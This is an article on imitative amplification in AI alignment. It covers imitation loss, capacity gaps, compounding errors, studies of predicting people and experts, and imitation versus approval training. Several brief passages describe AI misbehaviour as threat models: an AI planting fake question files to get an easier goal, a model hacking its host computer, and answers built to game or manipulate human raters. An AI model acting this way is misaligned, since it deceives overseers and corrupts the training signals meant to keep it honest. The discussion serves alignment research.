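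Finding the files may be the weakest step. *qaci the problem of blob location* distinguishes two ways it could fail. A program might pick out the wrong piece of the world, so that inserting a question produces garbage. Someone might also plant fakes. For example, an AI that wanted an easier goal could fill much of the universe with copies of the question file and convenient replies, so that the formula would find those instead.

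Developers would also have trouble detecting such a failure. Under counterfactual oversight, they can spot a bad prediction about a sampled question when the person replies. In QACI, the user only replies to the random file, so there is no real answer to compare with the AI's guess.

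## What counts as a good imitation when an exact one is impossible?

Even when developers know exactly what a labeller would do, the model may be unable to do it. Developers then need a way to decide which of the model's options comes closest. In *Against mimicry*, Christiano argued that the closest option by the usual measures can be useless.

### The robot that always drops the blocks

In his example, a person teaches a robot to stack blocks. The person succeeds in 95 per cent of trials and takes about three seconds. In the other 5 per cent, the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs ten seconds. It can also fail in a way that looks almost identical to the person's failures.

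If q is the share of trials in which the robot fails, the probabilities are:

| Outcome | Person | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Fast stack | 0.95 | 0 |
| Slow stack | 0 | 1 − q |
| Collapse | 0.05 | q |

The only outcome they share is the collapse. With the robot's probabilities as the weights, the KL divergence is

KL(robot‖person) = (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/0] + q ln(q/0.05)

The first term is infinite if the robot ever stacks slowly, because the person never does. At q = 1 that term disappears and leaves ln 20, or about 3.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). With the person's probabilities as the weights, the divergence is

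KL(person‖robot) = 0.95 ln(0.95/0) + 0.05 ln(0.05/q)

This is infinite whatever the robot does. A real model would give fast stacking a tiny probability instead of zero, so its loss would be large but finite. Training would then minimize the only part the robot controls, −0.05 ln q, which is smallest when q = 1. Ordinary behaviour cloning uses this version of the divergence, so it would teach the robot to drop the blocks every time.

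The table adds two other measures. One is the chance that a trial by the robot has the same outcome as a trial by the person. The other, total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities.

| Measure | q = 0 | q = 0.05 | q = 0.5 | q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL(robot‖person), lower is closer | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | 3.0 |
| Controllable part of KL(person‖robot), lower is closer | Infinite | 0.150 | 0.035 | 0 |
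| Chance of matching the person, higher is closer | 0% | 0.25% | 2.5% | 5% |
| Total variation distance, lower is closer | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |

Constant failure is the best imitation on the first three measures and ties for best on the fourth, total variation distance. That distance is the same for every failure rate of 5 per cent or more, and larger for a robot that never fails. At any of the tied rates, an ideal judge who watched one trial would have a 97.5 per cent chance of correctly identifying whether the person or the robot had performed it.

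The developers want the robot to stack the blocks slowly and successfully. The person never does this, so recording more demonstrations will not help. The example also weakens the main safety argument for copying, that the system will do nothing its user would not do. Christiano concluded that developers have no such guarantee with an imperfect copy, and should not want one. His fallback was to have the system maximise something, such as a rater's score, but he also looked for ways to repair imitation.

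### Would a better predictor solve the problem?

Michael Cohen, an AI safety researcher, did not see why good sequence prediction would fall short. In a forum discussion, he argued that a predictor that roughly follows Bayesian updating will learn every human behaviour it is able to learn. He accepted that it could fail as the robot does if it had too few examples or approximated Bayesian updating badly. But he thought that wanting the imitator simply to get the task done amounted to wishing for a safe general AI.

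His reply works if the robot could learn to stack quickly with more data or better training, but not if fast stacking is beyond it. In that case, a perfect predictor would forecast that the person will stack the blocks fast 95 per cent of the time, and the robot would still have to choose between stacking slowly and failing.

*Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) notes that many analyses of imitation learning assume the learner can represent the expert's behaviour exactly, and calls this assumption impractical. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) reports that when the assumption fails, it is computationally intractable to find the representable behaviour closest to the expert's from recorded demonstrations alone, under at least one standard measure of distance. So even with a sensible measure, training might not find the behaviour that scores best on it.

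### A labeller the model cannot keep up with

A model that answers questions can write any text that a labeller can, so it has no slow motors, but it is limited in what it can work out. Christiano later explained that he was mostly thinking of amplification, where these limits are certain to matter eventually. The labeller gets a better assistant in every round, but M stays the same size unless developers replace it with a larger model, so at some point Amp(M) will produce answers that M cannot reach in one call.

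Suppose the labeller is asked how many vehicles crossed a town's bridges last year. With M's help, the labeller works out the exact number 95 per cent of the time and writes "I don't know" otherwise. M, working alone, can only narrow the answer to 100 equally likely numbers. The imitation loss is lowest if M gives each of those numbers a probability of 0.95 per cent and "I don't know" a probability of 5 per cent. If M samples its answer from these probabilities, it will give a wrong number 94 per cent of the time. If it always gives its most probable answer, it will say "I don't know" every time, which is equivalent to dropping the blocks. A useful answer would be the range containing the 100 numbers, but the labeller never writes a range.

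M's uncertainty here follows a general rule. Zucchet and Linderman (2026), in *Divergence controls entropy in distillation*, studied how the choice of divergence affects a student model's entropy, a measure of how spread out its probabilities are. They proved that if training minimises KL(teacher‖student), as behaviour cloning does, then at the optimum

student's entropy = teacher's entropy + KL(teacher‖student)

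with each term averaged over the training data. In the bridge example, the labeller's entropy is 0.20 nats and the divergence is 0.95 ln 100, or 4.37, so M's entropy is 4.57. A student that can't match its teacher therefore ends up more uncertain than the teacher, not overconfident.

Reversing the divergence usually has the opposite effect, because the student gets a large penalty for any answer that the teacher would hardly ever give. In the bridge example, this would push M towards "I don't know", since the labeller would almost certainly never write the number M chose. Zucchet and Linderman also showed that the two versions train the student in nearly the same way when it is already close to its teacher and able to match it.

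Developers increasingly use the reversed version to train one language model to copy another, because it has worked better in practice, according to *Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026). With this version, a small student doesn't have to match the teacher's many unlikely words. But using it requires the teacher's probability for whatever the student writes. A labeller supplies only one written answer, so developers would have to estimate those probabilities with a model such as H′.

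Experiments with language models give some idea of how much a gap in ability matters. Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained students of different sizes on worked solutions to 7,500 mathematics problems. They compared long solutions with short ones, and solutions by a 72-billion-parameter teacher with those by a 3-billion-parameter one. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests for three of the students:

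| Student's parameters | Long solutions | Short solutions | Large teacher | Small teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

The smallest student learned more from simpler solutions and a weaker teacher, while the largest did better with more demanding material. Training the 3-billion-parameter student on one long solution for every four short ones raised its score to 45.9, higher than training it on either kind alone.

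In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026) added a missing comparison by testing the students before training. They found that, in most cases, training on either kind of solution had made the students worse. They then chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers were far ahead of the students. When they compared a large teacher with a small one, training clearly helped on 11 of these tasks. On eight of the 11, the smallest students showed signs of learning better from the weaker teacher. But where the teachers differed greatly in ability, students of the stronger teacher did at least as well as students of the weaker one.

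That is mildly encouraging for amplification, because it suggests that a labeller far ahead of M can still be a good teacher. However, the stronger teachers helped mainly by solving more problems, which gave their students more correct examples. Amplification would have no answer key to identify the correct examples.

### The cost of copying irrelevant detail

When a model's capacity is limited, it also matters what that capacity is used for. Wei Dai, who has written widely on AI safety, raised this point in reply to Cohen. People have biases and habitual errors, and a picture may trigger a memory that changes what they do next. A model trained to predict people has to account for all this, even when it is irrelevant to the task, whereas an agent trained to reach a goal needs to model people only as closely as the goal requires. Dai therefore expected that developers would be able to build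 capable and possibly dangerous goal-seeking agents before good imitations of people.

His objection has some support, because the imitation loss measures how predictable a detail is, not how much it matters. Suppose a written answer has ten places where most people are equally likely to use either of two phrases, and this labeller always uses the same one. Learning these habits lowers the loss by 10 ln 2, or about 6.9. If M also gives "yes" and "no" equal probability, learning the right answer lowers the loss by only ln 2, or about 0.69.

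Cohen answered that an imitator has to model people only in the situations they will face, while an agent trying to control the world has to model much more than a few people. He also expected an imperfect imitator to lose the quirks first, since the task determines most of what a person does at work. The phrasing example makes this doubtful for written answers, although habits of phrasing are easy to learn and may take up little of a model's capacity. Dai's objection is stronger for details that are irrelevant but hard to predict, such as which memory a picture will bring back.

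### Measures that leave things out

Developers could reduce this problem by scoring only the features they care about. *Selective similarity metrics for imitation* (jessicat, 2016) suggests several ways to do this, such as matching a few statistics of the person's behaviour. For instance, if people answer a question with a number, a model could predict the mean and spread of their answers and sample from a bell curve with those values. This loses any information the statistics leave out. If half the labellers say 10 and half say 90, the model's most likely answer will be 50, even though no labeller chose it.

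The model could also infer a reward that would explain the person's actions, then pursue that reward with human-like imperfections. For example, a robot that inferred the person wanted a standing pile could stack the blocks slowly. Developers can also add a score for matching exact behaviour to one for matching chosen features, and decide how much weight to give each.

In the block example, developers might score only whether the pile is standing at the end. Both KL divergences are then zero when the robot's failure rate, q, equals the person's rate of 0.05. The best imitation therefore stacks the blocks slowly 19 times out of 20 and knocks them over once, which is far better than constant failure but still copies the person's error rate. If developers instead reward the robot for matching the person's result in a single trial, the chance of a match is 0.95 − 0.9q, so the best robot never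 fails.

jessicat was unsure how safe such measures are, because a system that does part of a task in its own way may do that part dangerously. A score that covers only the final pile would not discourage the robot from sweeping a cup off the table on its way to the blocks.

Developers could instead keep every feature but treat some differences as smaller than others. One way is to set a penalty for swapping each pair of outcomes and use the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest total penalty for turning one distribution into another. If the penalty is 0.1 for swapping a slow stack for a fast one and 1 for swapping a collapse for either kind of stack, the distance is 0.095 for a robot that fails 5 per cent of the time and 0.95 for one that always fails. But if developers set a higher penalty for swapping a slow stack for a fast one than for swapping it for a collapse, constant failure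 becomes the best imitation again. The measure gives a sensible result only because the developers have already decided that success matters more than speed.

Setting these costs is harder when a robot learns from video, where the usual method compares individual frames. Huey, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning from a Single Temporally Misaligned Video*, showed that a Wasserstein reward of this kind can give a robot that completes the steps of a task in reverse the same score as one that completes them in the right order. A common alternative, dynamic time warping, respects the order but allows a robot to stall at an intermediate step until just before the end. Another method keeps the two recordings roughly in step, which assumes that robot and demonstrator move at similar speeds. *Robot Policy Learning with Temporal Optimal Transport Reward* (2024), which introduced this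 method, found that it worked with demonstrations at double speed but did badly at three or four times normal speed, and the person stacking blocks is more than three times as fast as the robot.

Huey and colleagues' own method, ORCA, rewards a robot for reaching the demonstrated steps in order, however long it takes. At each moment, ORCA estimates the probability that the robot has completed every step up to a given one, in the right order. It multiplies the estimate for all the earlier steps by a number that is high when the camera's view looks like the given step. If the result is lower than the previous moment's estimate, ORCA keeps the previous one. The robot therefore keeps credit for steps it has finished, but earns little credit for a step if it skipped the one before. A robot that stacks blocks slowly would still score close to 1 once it had placed them all. If the pile always collapsed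 after the second block, the robot would never get credit for the third.

On ten simulated manipulation tasks with mistimed demonstrations, robots trained with ORCA averaged 0.50 and those trained with the best frame-matching method averaged 0.11, where 1 is the demonstrator's score. ORCA fits Christiano's example well, but it learns from a single video, and someone has to choose a video in which the task succeeds.

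### Demonstrations made to be copied

Christiano's own solution, in *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, changes what the human demonstrates rather than how the imitation is measured. In a three-player game, Hugh, the human, performs a task, and Arthur, the AI in training, attempts it too. Eva, a second AI, tries to tell which of them produced which result. Arthur gains a point when Eva guesses wrong and loses one when she guesses right. Hugh tries to pass as Arthur, but he must always complete the task.

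In the block example, Eva would soon learn that fast stacks come from Hugh, and Hugh would respond by slowing down to ten seconds. Since he always succeeds, a collapse would now give Arthur away. Arthur's best strategy would be to stack the blocks slowly, as Hugh now does and as the developers want.

*Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* gives a similar example from a video game. The human player sometimes collects a star, which the AI can't learn to do. If Eva identifies humans by whether they collect stars, the AI may keep trying to collect them and score very few points, even though it could otherwise score as highly as the human. The human can fix this by studying Eva's rule and no longer collecting stars, while still playing for a high score.

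Arthur can learn only what lies in the "intersection" of his abilities and Hugh's. By Christiano's definition, the intersection can achieve a task unless Eva can attribute every way of doing it to either Hugh or Arthur, so that neither can succeed in any way she attributes to the other. The intersection can be much weaker than either player. For example, if Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, their intersection can't move at all.

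Cohen suspected that the scheme offered the worst of both imitation and approval, or at least nothing better than imitation. It improves on plain imitation in the block example, but it can lose a lot of ability, as the walking example shows. Christiano proposed to recover that ability by bootstrapping, in which Hugh uses AI assistants to act more like Arthur. For instance, Hugh might direct a game character with instructions such as "move to this point" instead of controlling each movement. Christiano was less certain that bootstrapping would work here than in the approval version.

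Eva must also be able to tell success from failure, or Arthur could fail without being caught, and Hugh must be able to understand her well enough to adapt. Both requirements get harder to meet as questions move beyond what people can judge.

Robotics researchers have tried simpler versions in which the teacher adapts without a third player. *Student-Informed Teacher Training* (2024) trained a teacher program to prefer behaviour that its student, which saw less of the surroundings, could copy. In one test, the teacher learned to go around a maze instead of through it, and the student then reached the target in every run, unlike students trained by the other methods.

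*Learning from an Imitable Teacher* (2026) set two conditions for a teacher a robot can copy. The teacher must act the same way in situations the student can't tell apart, and it must leave enough margin for the student's small errors. The original teacher sometimes paused for up to 25 time steps, while the student planned only eight steps at a time. A student that stopped in such a pause kept predicting "hold" and never moved again. The teacher also opened its gripper abruptly, and when the student did this slightly too early, the jolt turned the part by 12 to 15 degrees, beyond the 10-degree tolerance. The developers fixed these failures by changing the teacher, without altering the student's behaviour at run time.

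A labeller could adapt in the same way. In the bridge example, they could write down the range M can find instead of the exact number. But they would need to know what M can do, and would be withholding a better answer that later rounds could have built on.

### Copying what the demonstrator meant

The person in Christiano's example presumably doesn't mean to drop the blocks. Counterfactual behaviour cloning (Counter-BC) is a method for inferring what people intended from what they did. In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, Sagheb and Losey (2025) assume that all the demonstrations express one underlying way of doing the task, and that human error makes it look more complicated than it is.

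Counter-BC draws a circle of radius Δ around each recorded action and treats every action inside it as something the person might have meant. The loss is low when the robot confidently chooses any action inside the circle. A neural network tends to act similarly in similar situations, so it settles on a simple pattern that passes through as many circles as possible. The method is ordinary behaviour cloning when Δ is zero, but if Δ is very large, the robot can ignore the demonstrations and behave in any consistent way.

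Sagheb and Losey tested Counter-BC on a robot arm that played air hockey. Twenty people each steered the arm with a joystick for two minutes and sometimes missed the puck or hit it off-centre. The researchers trained robots on samples of between 10 and 160 seconds of this play. Across 50 rounds of training and testing, Counter-BC hit the puck more often than ordinary behaviour cloning and two other methods designed for imperfect demonstrations, but it took about five times as long to train as behaviour cloning.

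In the block example, Counter-BC might correct the slips that make the pile collapse, but it would probably not make up for the robot's slowness. If the person's arm moves at a speed of 1 and the robot's at about 0.3, the difference is 0.7, which is more than the radius of 0.2 to 0.5 that Sagheb and Losey recommend. They found that too large a radius can make the results worse than those of ordinary behaviour cloning.

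The method is also hard to apply to written answers. It works best when numerically close actions are also physically similar, as with the speed and direction of an arm. Two sentences that differ only by the word "not" are close on most simple measures but have opposite meanings.

Counter-BC also struggles when there are several good ways to do something. If some people steer around an obstacle on the left and others on the right, the robot will probably learn only one route. Differing goals are a more serious problem, because the robot would probably learn one group's task and drop the other's. Sagheb and Losey suggest sorting the demonstrations by intention first, which for labellers would mean finding out why each gave the answers they did.

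## How accurately do models imitate people?

A model can copy nearly every decision correctly and still do badly on a long task, because each decision affects the situations that follow. In behaviour cloning, the model learns only from situations the demonstrator got into. If a driver always keeps to the middle of the lane, a model that drifts onto the verge has no examples of how to steer back.

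The human predictor, H′, can end up in situations its training data doesn't cover in the same way when it stands in for the labeller. In the street-lamp example, H′ might produce a question about the town's yearly spending on electricity instead of on street lighting. The reply would be far too large, and no labeller's transcript would contain such a figure at that point, so H′ would have to predict the next question without a similar example to go on.

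### How fast errors grow

Suppose a task takes T steps, and the model makes a mistake with probability ε in the situations the expert meets. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell that the model can then make up to about εT² mistakes, because it has T chances to make a mistake and each one can lead to mistakes in up to T steps. With ε = 0.01 and T = 10, the bound is about one mistake per task. If mistakes didn't affect later steps, the average would be εT, or 0.1.

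The table compares these figures with an invented task in which every step after the first slip is also wrong:

| Steps (T) | Mistakes if slips have no lasting effect (εT) | Mistakes if every step after a slip is wrong | Bound (εT²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.2 | 1.97 | 4 |
| 100 | 1 | 37.2 | 100 |

Going from 10 to 20 steps nearly quadruples the mistakes in the invented task.

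Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. Developers let the current model attempt the task, then ask what the expert would have done in each situation the model reached. They add the expert's answers to all the earlier data, train a new model and repeat. A driving model that drifts towards the verge then gets examples of how to steer back. In tests on a racing game and Super Mario Bros., DAgger did better than previous methods.

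With enough rounds, the bound falls to about uεT, where u is the most that one wrong action can add to the total loss if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the loss is the number of actions that differ from the expert's, u is at most 1, and the bound for the ten-step task is about 0.1 extra mistakes. But if a mistake cannot be undone, u can be as large as T, and the bound is back to εT². Also, ε is now the error rate in the situations that the models get into, rather than in the expert's situations. The models' situations may be harder, so the rate may no longer be 0.01.

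### When ordinary copying is enough

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) later showed, in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, that behaviour cloning's mistakes need not grow with the square of the task's length if developers use the logarithmic loss, which is the usual one. They considered how often the model departs from the expert at any point in a demonstration, whereas the older argument works out an error rate for each step.

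The idea is easiest to see with an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation. Training can then eliminate any candidate rule that differs from a demonstration at even one step. Suppose there are a million candidate rules and 1,000 demonstrations of a ten-step task. Ignoring constant factors, a rule that matches every demonstration will depart from the expert in at most about ln(1,000,000)/1,000 of attempts, or 1.4 per cent. At worst, a departure makes all ten steps wrong, which gives an average of 0.14 mistakes per attempt. The older argument treats the same 1.4 per cent as the error rate per step and multiplies it by 10², giving 1.4 mistakes.

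This result has three conditions:

- The candidate rules include the expert's own, an assumption known as realizability.
- The model applies one rule throughout the task and does not learn a separate rule for each step.
- The expert is deterministic, as in the example.

If the model learns separate rules for each step, the bound again grows with the square of the length. Foster and colleagues proved that quadratic growth is unavoidable in the worst case when the expert sometimes acts at random, though growth can be linear when mistakes are easy to recover from. They also proved that asking the expert during training, as DAgger does, brings no general improvement without further assumptions about the candidate rules.

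Experiments tested the theory on a simulated walking robot and an Atari game. Relative to the total score available, the imitating models did no worse on longer tasks. The results for text generation were similar but less clear. In the robot and game tests, the demonstrators were programs trained by reinforcement learning, which are more consistent than most people.

Imitative amplification is likely to break at least two of the conditions. Labellers don't always give the same answer to the same question, and Amp(M) will eventually produce answers that M cannot match in one call. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025) finds that when a model cannot represent the expert, training it to predict the next token can multiply the smallest achievable error by a factor that grows with the length of the sequence. In the worst case, any efficient algorithm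 is unlikely to do much better. Whether access to the expert would help is still an open question, which is important for amplification because labellers stay available throughout training.

### Covering the subquestions

M usually answers a subquestion in one call, so the "situations" it has to cope with are the questions it receives. The question distribution, D, has to cover all the subquestions that H or H′ will ask. Suppose M has trained on something similar to 99 per cent of them, the gaps are independent, and each question leads to ten subquestions. M will be prepared for all ten about 90 per cent of the time. If each of those leads to ten more, there are 110 subquestions, and M will be prepared for all of them only 33 per cent of the time. A gap does not always ruin the final answer, since H may notice a bad reply, but H′ has to have learnt to notice it too. (How errors spread through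 a large tree also depends on whether the people in it can correct one another.)

The subquestions also change as M improves. At first, a labeller who wants to know how much a town would save on electricity has to ask about the power of each lamp, the hours it is lit and the price per unit of electricity. Once M can estimate the saving directly, the labeller will ask for it in one question and move on to larger questions, such as how the lamps compare with other ways to spend $480,000. A fixed list of training questions would have too many small questions and too few large ones. The small ones still matter because the labeller may go back to them to check a doubtful estimate.

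To keep up, developers could follow DAgger and record the subquestions that H and H′ ask in each round, then add them to D. Sampling only users' questions would miss most of these subquestions. But developers could not pool the answers from every round, as DAgger does, because DAgger's expert is equally good throughout, whereas the labeller's answers improve as M does. An answer from the second round may be wrong by the standards of the tenth, and a model trained on both would learn a mixture. Christiano and colleagues' 2018 system largely avoided this problem because H′ kept producing new answers with the latest M, and the system used each answer only about ten times.

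### Predicting particular people

Copying a labeller also requires predicting what one person will say, and people are not fully consistent in their answers. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park and colleagues (2024) measured both how well a model predicts a person's answers and how consistent those answers are. They recorded two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans and gave each transcript to a language model, which then answered survey questions as that person. The participants answered the same questions themselves, and again two weeks later.

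On the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, the models matched 69 per cent of participants' answers, while the participants matched 81 per cent of their own earlier answers. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the headline result of 85 per cent. This adjustment is reasonable because a model's score shouldn't be lowered for missing answers that the person would not repeat.

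A model can score highly while knowing little about the individual. Suppose 80 per cent of people answer yes to a question, and people repeat their own answer 90 per cent of the time. A model that says yes for everyone is right 80 per cent of the time, which is 89 per cent of the ceiling. In the Park study, models given only demographic details about each person reached 71 per cent of the ceiling, so the interviews added 14 points.

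A larger test in 2025 found less accurate imitation. *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities for Further Improvement* covers 19 studies that compared people with "digital twins", language models given extensive data about those people. Across 164 outcomes, the correlation between a person's answers and their twin's averaged about 0.2, so the twins accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation between people. The twins' answers also varied less than people's. Detailed personal data helped the models predict how people differed from one another, but did little to improve their predictions of exact answers.

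The two results are compatible, because answers that most people share count towards accuracy, while correlation measures only how people differ. Which measure matters for amplification depends on the labellers. If any careful person would answer a question in the same way, a model that copies the average person loses little. But if a company hires a few people because they are unusually good at splitting questions, it wants the model to copy what sets them apart. The company would at least have more useful data than these researchers did, because a labeller might leave thousands of recorded decisions on the same kind of task.

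### Predicting expert judgement

Survey answers are mostly about the person who gives them, but many of the questions that amplification is meant for, such as which research is worth doing, call for expert judgement. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could predict which of two AI safety research proposals experienced researchers would prefer.

The study started from 93 proposals by professional researchers and used Claude Opus 4.6 to infer questions that might have prompted them. The model then wrote three new proposals for each of 45 such questions, 135 in total. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. They had about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion.

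Before the discussions, two researchers preferred the same proposal 53 per cent of the time, barely more than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. After the discussions, researchers who said they were strongly confident agreed with people outside their discussion 68 per cent of the time. Discussion alone did not have this effect, since agreement after the discussions was only 49 per cent when Baig and colleagues included judgements of every confidence level.

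Misreading, which a second reading can correct, caused 17 per cent of the disagreements. More often, the researchers had different expectations about how well a technique would work (23 per cent) or weighed a proposal's importance, novelty and chance of success differently (21 per cent).

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had judged with strong confidence and scored at least two points apart. They allowed each proposal in at most ten pairs, which left 92 pairs from 50 proposals. To estimate how well another expert would do, they took a score for each proposal from researchers who had not discussed it with the first one. The higher-scoring proposal was the first researcher's choice 77 per cent of the time. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83 per cent.

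| Who judged the proposals | Agreement with the expert's choice |
|---|---|
| Other researchers, all first-round judgements | 53% |
| Other researchers, the 92 selected pairs | 77% |
| Best model (Claude Fable 5), the 92 selected pairs | 60% |
| Weakest model, the 92 selected pairs | About 41% |

Only Fable 5 scored clearly above chance, though by a narrow margin. It improved from 48 to 60 per cent with more time to reason. With 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way, so the test cannot rank the models reliably. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the leading models on general tests of AI agents.

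Part of the gap arose because the models often judged proposals by how well they answered the question that had prompted them. Both the researchers and the models had been told not to dwell on this. Fable 5 was right on 69 per cent of the 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. Together with its overall score, this implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. That is much worse than guessing, which suggests that it was applying the wrong standard rather than none. When Baig and colleagues hid the prompting question, models did 17 points better on those 18 pairs.

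Showing the models examples of researchers' past preferences did not reliably help either, as some improved and others did not. The models' explanations often relied on simple rules, such as checking which techniques a particular researcher tended to like. H′ might similarly learn that a labeller usually asks about maintenance costs without learning when the question is worth asking.

The 77 per cent figure also needs careful interpretation, because the experts had the advantage of discussing the proposals before settling on their scores, while each model worked alone. The selection also favoured pairs on which experts were likely to agree. For a typical pair, one researcher's view is a poor guide to another's, so "what an expert would prefer" hardly identifies an answer unless developers specify which expert they mean.

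A model that predicts experts poorly can still do their work well. In *TasteVal*, Sherburn (2026) gave models and 24 human experts eight open-ended problems in AI research. Each model planned experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, reached the same score as the best human attempt with less than half the experimental computing. Because the tasks had measurable results, a model could do well without choosing the experiments a person would have chosen. A system that only imitated the experts would have had no incentive to find better experiments.

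### Style and skill

Some features of an expert's work are easier to copy than others. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 research proposals by six models with papers that human researchers later published. The models took up many of the same tasks and methods but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. When experts rated proposals and papers without knowing which were which, the models' work came closest to the human work in presentation and fell furthest behind in expected success. Proposals with ideas found in no human paper did worst, so the models probably hadn't found good directions that people had overlooked.

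An earlier study found the same pattern in models that copied another model. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2024), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained language models with between 1.5 and 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Crowdworkers rated the trained models' answers as competitive with ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and reasoning, the training closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. The models had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but not its accuracy, and the crowdworkers had not noticed the difference in accuracy.

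Those models were small by today's standards, and copying can pass on real skill, as it did on most of Kajitsuka and colleagues' reasoning tasks. Still, the ChatGPT result suggests that if developers judge M by whether its answers read like the labeller's, they may approve it when it has learnt only to sound right. A better test would use questions with known answers, on subjects that the training data barely covers.

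This is a particular concern in amplification, because the labeller builds each new answer from M's replies. If M has learnt an engineer's assured tone but not the engineer's accuracy, the labeller will have no reason to doubt a wrong figure from its tone.

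## Why copy people's answers instead of training for their approval?

Hubinger preferred copying because people can describe what perfect copying would produce, but nobody can yet do the same for perfect approval-seeking. Training for approval does look easier, since a labeller only has to recognise a good answer, and it lets the model find answers that no labeller would have written.

### What perfect training would produce

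Hubinger calls a loss function "outer aligned at optimum" if every model that reaches the lowest possible loss is at least trying to do what people want. Such a model can still make honest mistakes. For example, a perfect copy of people who forget to carry when adding would get sums wrong, but it could still be trying to do what people want.

No real model reaches the lowest possible loss, but Hubinger thinks it matters whether a model that did would be safe, because of Goodhart's law. Developers tend to keep a loss function as their models improve, and a stronger model gets closer to the minimum. If models at the minimum are harmful, progress in machine learning makes the problem worse. Even if they are safe, a model can still go wrong before reaching the minimum, for instance by learning a different goal that happens to score well.

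A commenter objected that no loss function based on outputs could pass this test, because for any optimal model there is another that gives the same answers and also hacks the computer it runs on. Hubinger replied that he would define a model's output to include every channel through which it can act.

The optimum of imitative amplification is HCH. HCH may or may not be safe, but its parts are people, so an analyst can reason about how they would behave. The optimum of approval-based amplification is harder to describe, because the labeller consults M while rating M's answers, and training has pushed M's replies to those questions towards high ratings too. The result is a tree that alternates people with models, where each model gives the answer that the part of the tree below it would rate highest. This is different from a model that gives the answer HCH would rate highest.

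Such a tree is dangerous if ratings can be gamed. Imagine that one in 100,000 possible answers to the street-lamp question is a misleading text that labellers would rate above any honest answer. A labeller writing an answer will almost never produce one, but a model that compares a million random candidates will find about ten and choose one of them.

Debate is meant to prevent this. Two AI systems argue for different answers, each can attack the other's claims, and a human judge picks the winner. Hubinger doubted that this is enough, because a false claim may be more persuasive than a true one or offer fewer points to attack. His more basic objection was that to know whether debate is outer aligned at optimum, someone would have to understand superhuman play in a game where people judge arbitrary text.

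His argument shows that nobody can vouch for the optimum of approval or debate, which is weaker than showing that either optimum is bad.

### Rating an answer by its closeness to one's own

Training for approval could perhaps be turned into copying if labellers wrote their own answer before seeing the model's, then rated the model's answer by how close it was to theirs. An exact match would get the highest rating, so the optimum would seem to be HCH again.

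Hubinger was sceptical because the labeller still reads the model's answer before rating it. A labeller who has written "yes, in about four and a half years" might read a fluent case for "no" that mentions the cost of disposing of the old lamps, decide that this is what they had really meant, and give it full marks. The model would then have an incentive to persuade the labeller.

The ordinary imitation loss gives no such incentive. A program computes it from the recorded answer and the probability that M gave to that answer, so nobody has to read what M would have written. Hubinger considers this the defining difference between the two methods.

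Another commenter doubted that replacing the human reader with a program would help, since a program that evaluates a manipulative answer might be manipulated too. That is a fair worry if the program is a neural network trained to judge whether two answers mean the same thing, but it doesn't apply if the program only computes the logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the human's answer.

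M's answers to subquestions still influence the labeller, but training has pushed those answers towards what a person would have written rather than what earns the best rating.

### Searching for approval inside the tree

William Saunders, who posts as William_S, argued that the difference disappears if labellers may do whatever they like. A labeller could answer a question by going through a huge number of possible texts, using M to rate each one, and writing down the highest-rated one. With perfect distillation and unlimited computation, Saunders wrote, a model trained to copy this labeller would converge on the same most-approved answer as a model trained by reinforcement learning.

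Christiano made the same point with a method that needs no huge search. To solve a task, the labeller asks M for two solutions, generates a third at random, and submits the best of the three. Suppose the starting model answers at random, copying is perfect and the labeller always ranks answers in the same way. After one round, M's answer is as good as the best of three random ones. After two rounds it is as good as the best of seven, and after k rounds the best of 2^(k+1) − 1. If one in 100,000 answers is a misleading text that outranks every honest one, the risk grows like this:

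| Rounds completed | M's answer matches the best of | Chance that it is misleading |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.001% |
| 5 | 63 | 0.06% |
| 10 | 2,047 | 2% |
| 15 | 65,535 | 48% |
| 20 | 2,097,151 | Over 99.9% |

This process uses no reward, and the labeller never looks at more than three answers at a time. Christiano said this way of dividing a task was dangerous in the same way as reinforcement learning, and he wanted a different one.

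Wei Dai and the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that Saunders had not described imitation. If the amplified labeller makes only a limited search, perhaps out of caution, a copy should do the same. Shah regarded both of Saunders's procedures as reinforcement learning, and Hubinger also classed both as training for approval. Saunders answered that labellers can search without limit by default. Developers could forbid this, but they would first have to work out what a safe, limited search looks like, and the system might lose much of its ability.

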